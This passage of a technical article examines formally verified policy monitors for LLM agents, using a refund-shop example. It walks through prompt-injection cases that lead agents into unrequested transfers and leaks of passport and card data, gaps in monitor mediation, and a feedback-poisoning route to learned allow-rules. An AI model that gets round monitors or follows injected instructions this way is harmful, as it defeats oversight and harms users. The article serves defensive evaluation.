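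Sankar and colleagues found that customer-service and travel attacks scored only on the agent's answer succeeded 41.0 per cent of the time without a guard and 30.2 per cent with LEANGUARD. In the medical domain, direct attacks that needed a tool call, such as ordering an excessive test, never succeeded, but those that could work through the answer alone, such as manipulating a diagnosis, still succeeded in 21 to 37 per cent of runs, depending on the type of attack.

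### The dispute over whether proof is needed

Yu and colleagues argue that most of the benefit is available without a prover. Their structural checks found every structural defect they observed in the airline and retail rules, using only the rules, the tool descriptions and two small tables. They agree that VeriGuard offers a stronger guarantee, but note that someone must write a formal contract for each policy and maintain the verification software.

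Proofs added little to benchmark scores in these experiments. NOMOS stopped all the banking attacks without a proof, and the success rate of attacks on VeriGuard had reached zero before verification began. When He and colleagues tested Soteria's parts separately, proofs also added little to its task success.

A proof covers inputs that no benchmark contains. If attempts were independent, a monitor that lets through 1 per cent of attacks would still have about a 6 per cent chance (0.99²⁸⁸) of stopping all 288 in the banking test. They weren't independent, because the test repeated the same 144 combinations of task and attack goal. An attacker also doesn't need to choose inputs at random, and can keep looking for one that makes the policy fail.

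Structural checks can miss a mistake like the broken cap from the tests. In NOMOS, the mistake would be in the code behind a condition such as `within_daily_cap`, which those checks do not examine. A replay on honest customers would not reveal it either, but a verifier with the correct contract would.

A proof would not have caught several of NOMOS's failures. If a clause is missing from both the rules and the contract, the verifier cannot detect the omission. In one travel run, an injected instruction made the agent create a calendar event. The written policy required the user to have asked for that event, but the compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change, so the user's request for an email satisfied it. A proof would have exposed the mismatch only if somebody had written the contract from the policy instead of from the rule.

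Structural checks and a careful review probably remove more errors per hour of work than a proof would when a rule combines a few well-tested conditions. The case for proof is stronger when a policy has its own arithmetic or keeps a running total, as Rule A does. None of the three evaluations measures how often such code is still wrong after passing structural checks and review.

### An experiment that could settle it

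To separate the two positions, an experiment would have to hold everything constant except the proof:

1. People who know the business write and review a formal specification for a large set of rules, including rules with running totals and exceptions. Nobody may change it afterwards.
2. A language model that has not seen the specification drafts several policies for each rule from the ordinary wording.
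3. Every draft goes through structural checks, tests and a replay of recorded runs. The developers repair or reject the faulty ones.
4. A verifier checks the survivors against the specification. The researchers count how many it rejects and determine which of its counterexamples could occur in the running system.
5. Attackers who can read the policies get a fixed amount of time to get a forbidden call through, first with the unproved survivors and then with the proved versions. The agent, the monitor and its response to refusals stay the same.

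The experiment also needs to compare proof with random testing, which takes less work. A program can generate thousands of random inputs and check the policy's answers against the specification. This would find the broken cap within seconds. It would probably miss a policy that wrongly allows any refund when the day's total is exactly 99.99 euros, since a random total in whole cents hits that value about once in 10,000 tries. An attacker who has read the code could reach that total with one refund of 99.99 euros and then ask for 5,000.

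Most organizations could do without the proof if random testing leaves almost no reachable counterexamples for the verifier to find. But if attackers regularly get past the unproved policies and fail against the proved ones, then policies that score zero on today's benchmarks still have errors that only a proof would remove.

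## What the proof guarantees for the running system

A proof is about the policy, but the shop cares about the refunds that actually leave its account. It needs to know that no executed action breaks the requirement. The proof supports that conclusion only together with several other premises:

1. The specification captures what the shop meant by the requirement.
2. The policy satisfies the specification for every permitted input.
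3. The verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim, and the code in use is the code it checked.
4. The facts that the monitor gives the policy are true.
5. Mediation is complete, so a refund goes out only if the monitor has checked it and the policy has allowed it.
6. The refund tool does what its description says, and nothing relevant changes between the check and the payment.

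Because mediation is complete, the policy must have allowed any refund that has gone out. The proof, a sound verifier and unchanged code guarantee that the refund call met the specification, given the facts the policy received. Those facts were true, so the call also met the specification according to the shop's real records. The tool paid exactly what the call described, and nothing changed between the check and the payment, so the payment met the specification too. The specification captures the requirement, so the refund broke neither Rule A nor Rule B.

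If a forbidden refund does go out, at least one premise was false. Sankar and colleagues give a similar conditional guarantee for LEANGUARD: the agent cannot cause a change that the Lean policy denies, as long as the monitor's observations match the real environment and every consequential call passes through the monitor. They add that their proofs do not catch errors or omissions made while translating the written policy into Lean.

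### What an assessor should ask for

Anyone who has to approve the system, such as an auditor or an insurer, should ask for separate evidence for each premise.

| Premise | Usual status | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The specification captures the requirement | Assumed after a review | A list of all clauses, each with its rule or the reason it has none; the manager's decisions on borderline cases |
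| The policy satisfies the specification | Proved | The contract, and a proof that the assessor can rerun |
| The verifier is sound and the code is unchanged | Soundness assumed; identity of the code checked | The verifier's version and any unproved assumptions; matching fingerprints of the proved and deployed files |
| The monitor's facts are true | Tested or assumed | The source of every input; error rates measured against an attacker who knows how the monitor works |
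| Mediation is complete | Tested or assumed | A list of everything that can log in to the payment provider; attempts to pay without the monitor |
| Tools behave as described and the state holds still | Tested or assumed | Trial runs on a copy of the payment system, including simultaneous refunds |

Only the second row is usually proved in full. Moon and Varshney also prove part of the fifth, but only for the actions and effects in their model of the framework.

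The shop can test two of the premises every month by comparing the payment provider's statement with the monitor's log. A refund that appears only on the statement must have bypassed the monitor. If a refund appears in both but the amounts differ, the tool is doing something its description leaves out, such as adding the delivery charge. This comparison finds a problem only after the money has gone, but someone with no knowledge of formal methods can do it.

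Replaying recorded decisions can show whether the live monitor applied the policy correctly. Sankar and colleagues replayed the histories of their monitored τ²-bench runs in Lean and reproduced all 7,720 decisions. But a replay uses the recorded facts, so it would also reproduce a decision based on incorrect information.

### How one weak premise sets the limit

Suppose a language model reads the refund amount for the policy and misreads 1 per cent of forbidden proposals in such a way that the policy admits them. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 forbidden proposals runs is

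1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

The result is the same even if the policy is perfect. Halving the misreading rate still leaves a 39 per cent chance. To bring that below 1 per cent, the shop would need a misreading rate of about one in 10,000.

An attacker who finds one wording that the model misreads can reuse it and succeed more often than expected from these figures. Taking the amount from the structured call removes this source of error, and the shop should do that before spending more effort on the proof.

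Ordinary code can also get a fact wrong. In one test of NOMOS by Yu and colleagues, a user asked the agent to delete file 11. The monitor blocked that deletion but allowed the agent to delete file 1 instead, because its matching code treated file 1 as named by the user. The number 1 appeared in the request only as a list number.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how to combine guarantees of different strength by dividing an agent's safeguards into layers, where each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. In the refund shop, the gateway could guarantee that every amount is a whole number of cents, and this would be the precondition in the policy's contract.

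If developers can estimate how likely each layer is to fail, they can bound the risk for the whole system. The chance that at least one layer fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the failures are independent. The same bound applies to the six premises. If five of them each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing within a year and the sixth has a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one fails is at most 10.5 per cent. Eliminating the risk from the first five would only lower that bound to 10 per cent.

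In practice, nobody can reliably estimate how likely it is that the specification captures what the manager meant. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating such bounds from real runs, which depend on one another, as an open problem. They also claim that safe deployment requires at least three layers: one that checks the plan against the user's intent and the rules, one that checks the state of the world, and one that controls the agent's movements. The third layer matters for a robot but hardly for a refund assistant, so the claim is less convincing for agents that only call software.

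### Where verified systems have failed

Older verified software gives some idea of which premises fail in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate several computers and came with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

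Eleven of the 16 bugs were in unproved code that connected the proved parts to the network, the disk or the users. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues found none in the proved protocols. They also built a testing toolkit aimed at the unproved connections, and it could detect 13 of the bugs automatically.

The pattern appeared again a year later in FSCQ, a file system with a proof that it survives crashes. *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (Mohan, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) reported a bug that lost data. The fault was in unverified code that linked the verified part to the rest of the system.

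These studies cover a few research systems and count only the bugs that somebody found, so they do not give a failure rate for agent monitors. But they support the usual advice to concentrate tests on the code around a proof. For the refund shop, that means concentrating on the adapter that looks up the payment record and the code that passes an allowed refund to the provider.

LEANGUARD's results point to similar places. In the monitored τ²-bench runs, a language model acting as judge flagged 182 calls that the monitor had admitted:

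- 71 concerned consent. The monitor had a confirmation on record, but the judge did not accept the dialogue as consent.
- 69 concerned behaviour for which the Lean policy had no rule or changes for which it required no confirmation.
- 37 concerned facts that the monitor could see and the judge could not.
- 5 changed no data.

The judge makes mistakes, so this is not a count of LEANGUARD's errors. But the first two groups concern whether the monitor's facts are true and whether the specification is complete, and Lean cannot determine either.

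Complete mediation also needs testing by people who try to get around it. In 2026, agents under test reached external systems that their developers had assumed they could not access.

### Harm that the rules allow

Even if all six premises hold, the agent can do damage that the requirement permits. In the banking tests of NOMOS, one attack tried to make the agent send a transfer that included the account number of someone with whom the user had recently shared a pizza. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent money to a payee already in the account's history, nearly always that person. The transfers totaled 710 dollars. The attacker received nothing, but the user had not asked for these payments. The monitor allowed them because the policy permits payments to known payees.

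The same thing happened in 7 of 144 runs with an adaptive attack. In the Llama runs described earlier, $40,000 of the $41,250 went out in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

The banking policy forbids changes that the user did not request, so Yu and colleagues are only partly right that it permits these payments. The compiled rule is weaker than the clause it came from because it counts any payment to a known payee as requested. Closing the gap would require a rule that ties each payment to a request for that particular payment, which Yu and colleagues have not tested.

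Another of their cases fits the description better. A user asked the agent to email a certain address, and an injected instruction made it send the user's passport and credit card numbers there. The written policy forbids sending such details only if the user has not named the address, so this email complied with both the policy and the compiled rule.

The refund shop has the same weakness. Neither of its rules requires the customer to have returned anything. A planted instruction could make the assistant refund 100 euros to each of 1,000 customers in a day, always to the original card. The shop would lose 100,000 euros, and the assistant would not have broken either rule. The shop could add a rule that requires a registered return for each refund and another that limits its total refunds per day.

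A limit of this kind is useful even when nobody can foresee the particular abuse. On DTap, LEANGUARD's permissions specify the resource, the operation, a maximum amount and a period of validity. LEANGUARD also requires a second party to review the exact content before the agent publishes something or places an order. Sankar and colleagues point out that such a review shows only that somebody approved the content, which may still be wrong.

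### When the guarantee lapses

A premise can become false even if nobody changes the policy. Suppose the refund tool takes amounts in cents, and the payment provider changes it to take euros. The monitor approves a refund of 4,000 cents, and the tool pays out 4,000 euros. The proof still succeeds, because neither the policy nor its contract has changed.

| What changes | What the shop has to do |
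|---|---|
| The policy code | Rerun the proof and the tests, and compare which calls the old and new versions allow |
| A requirement | Have the manager review a new specification, then prove and test the policy against it |
| A tool, or the meaning of one of its arguments | Try out the tool again and review the code that fills in the policy's inputs; redo the proof if the contract changes |
| The list of tools or services | Check whether the new one offers another route to a refund |
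| A database field | Check the lookup that reads it |
| The verifier | Rerun every proof |
| The agent's language model | Repeat the live tests, and measure error rates again if a model supplies or judges any facts; the proof stands |

Some of this work is quick. After an edit to a LEANGUARD policy, the shop would have to redo only the theorems about its own rules. NOMOS repeats most of its structural checks whenever it loads a rule file, but it checks tool arguments only when it compiles the rules. If a tool update renames an argument that a rule depends on, NOMOS will not detect the problem when it loads the old file.

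The proof still holds if the language model is replaced, but the amount of harm the agent does within the rules can change. Under the same three banking rules, the share of attacked runs in which the agent sent money to known payees was nearly three times as high with Llama as with Gemma.

A monitor can detect some changes by itself. On DTap, LEANGUARD compares each call with a reviewed tool description. It stopped 839 telecom calls that would have added a record, because the fields differed from the reviewed ones or the record had an unreviewed status. A check like this would detect a renamed argument but miss the change from cents to euros, because the call looks the same after that change.

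The middle layer that Bensalem and colleagues propose applies the idea more widely. Before the agent acts, it checks whether the system is certified for the current situation. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. The layer blocks the visit to a room closed for a clinical procedure, and allows the robot through a dim corridor at reduced speed. The refund shop could store fingerprints of its tool descriptions and database layout with each proof, and stop all refunds if one no longer matches. Bensalem and colleagues consider how to weaken guarantees gradually as conditions drift from the certified ones an open problem.

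### How VEPA revises a policy from feedback

In most of these systems, people decide when to change the policy. VEPA, which Nguyen and colleagues published in October 2026, instead starts with an empty policy and learns its rules while the agent is in use. Each rule allows or refuses an action if the action's eight-field record meets certain conditions. If no rule applies, VEPA makes no decision and can leave the action to a language model.

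After each batch of actions, VEPA updates the policy as follows:

1. It receives labels stating whether some of the past actions should have gone ahead.
2. It separates the actions that the policy decided correctly from those it got wrong or left undecided.
3. A language model proposes a patch, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
4. A program, the verifier, rejects the patch if the new policy is malformed or contradicts itself.
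5. VEPA scores each surviving version on how well it repairs the failures and how well it preserves the correct decisions. After up to 30 proposals, it picks the version whose weaker score is highest.
6. A rule in the chosen version takes effect only once enough labels support it.

The verifier can find contradictions exactly, because every field has a fixed list of possible values. For example, the rules "refuse if the data are confidential" and "allow if the recipient is a manager" both apply to confidential data sent to a manager, so the verifier rejects the policy and returns this case to the language model. Removing this step lowered the final F1 score (which combines precision and recall, here averaged over "allow" and "refuse") by 0.13, more than any other change that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

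But the verifier has no specification to compare the rules with. A policy of "allow every refund" would pass because it is well formed and free of contradictions. "Verified" therefore means much less here than in VeriGuard, where a proof shows that the code satisfies a contract. The argument above would have no support for its premise that the policy satisfies the specification.

The learned rules were better than the alternatives but often wrong. By the end of two of the tests, they decided 80 and 88 per cent of new actions, with F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.76. The best alternatives scored 0.79 and 0.67 on the same actions. In a combined test, VEPA's updates reversed 3.8 per cent of previously correct decisions, compared with 6.6 to 12.7 per cent for the other methods. VEPA is designed to avoid such reversals, but it allows some to repair other failures.

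Missing data can also trigger a rule that permits an action. For example, an unknown recipient meets the condition "the recipient is not external" unless the rule explicitly excludes unknown recipients.

### How much evidence activates a rule

VEPA starts by treating all values of a rule's error rate *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* labels that agree with the rule and *c* that contradict it, the estimate of *q* follows a Beta(1 + *c*, 1 + *s*) distribution. The rule takes effect once the median of this distribution is at most 5 per cent. That takes 13 supporting labels if none contradict the rule, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do.

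The median is a lenient standard. After 13 supporting labels and no contradictions, the chance that the true error rate exceeds 5 per cent is still

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49 per cent.

VEPA would need 58 supporting labels to bring this chance down to 5 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that the policy could grow from little feedback, but developers can set a stricter level. The real risk may be higher than the estimate, because VEPA can count the same labels that led the language model to propose the rule. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a stricter system could count only feedback that arrives after the rule is proposed.

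### Poisoned feedback

Attackers can also exploit learning from feedback. Suppose the shop used VEPA for its refunds and let customers report refusals as mistakes. An attacker with several accounts asks for refunds to gift cards and reports 13 refusals. The language model then proposes a rule that allows such refunds. If an existing rule forbids them, the verifier detects the contradiction, but the patch can also delete or narrow the old rule. With few honest labels about gift cards, the new version appears to fix 13 failures and break almost nothing. The 13 reports are also enough to activate the rule.

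A few labels from honest users would make this harder, because the attacker needs more fake reports for each label that contradicts them. But fake reports are easy to submit if anyone can open an account.

Nguyen and colleagues tested two kinds of bad feedback. When they reversed 10 per cent of the labels at random, VEPA's final F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for AGrail, the better of two rivals that keep their rules in ordinary language. When they instead corrupted 10 per cent of the labels, all on prompt-injection examples, VEPA scored 0.83 and the best rival scored 0.81.

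These scores combine all kinds of action, so they do not show how many prompt injections the altered policy let through. Also, nobody chose labels to activate one particular rule, the way the gift-card attacker does. Nguyen and colleagues leave stronger defences against targeted poisoning to future work.

VEPA could not replace the shop's proved policy, because its conditions only compare fields with lists of fixed values and so cannot add up the day's refunds for Rule A. The shop could still use VEPA as an additional filter, keeping the proved policy unchanged and allowing a refund only if that policy allows it and no learned rule refuses it. Poisoned feedback could then block legitimate refunds, but it could not make the monitor allow one that the proved policy refuses.
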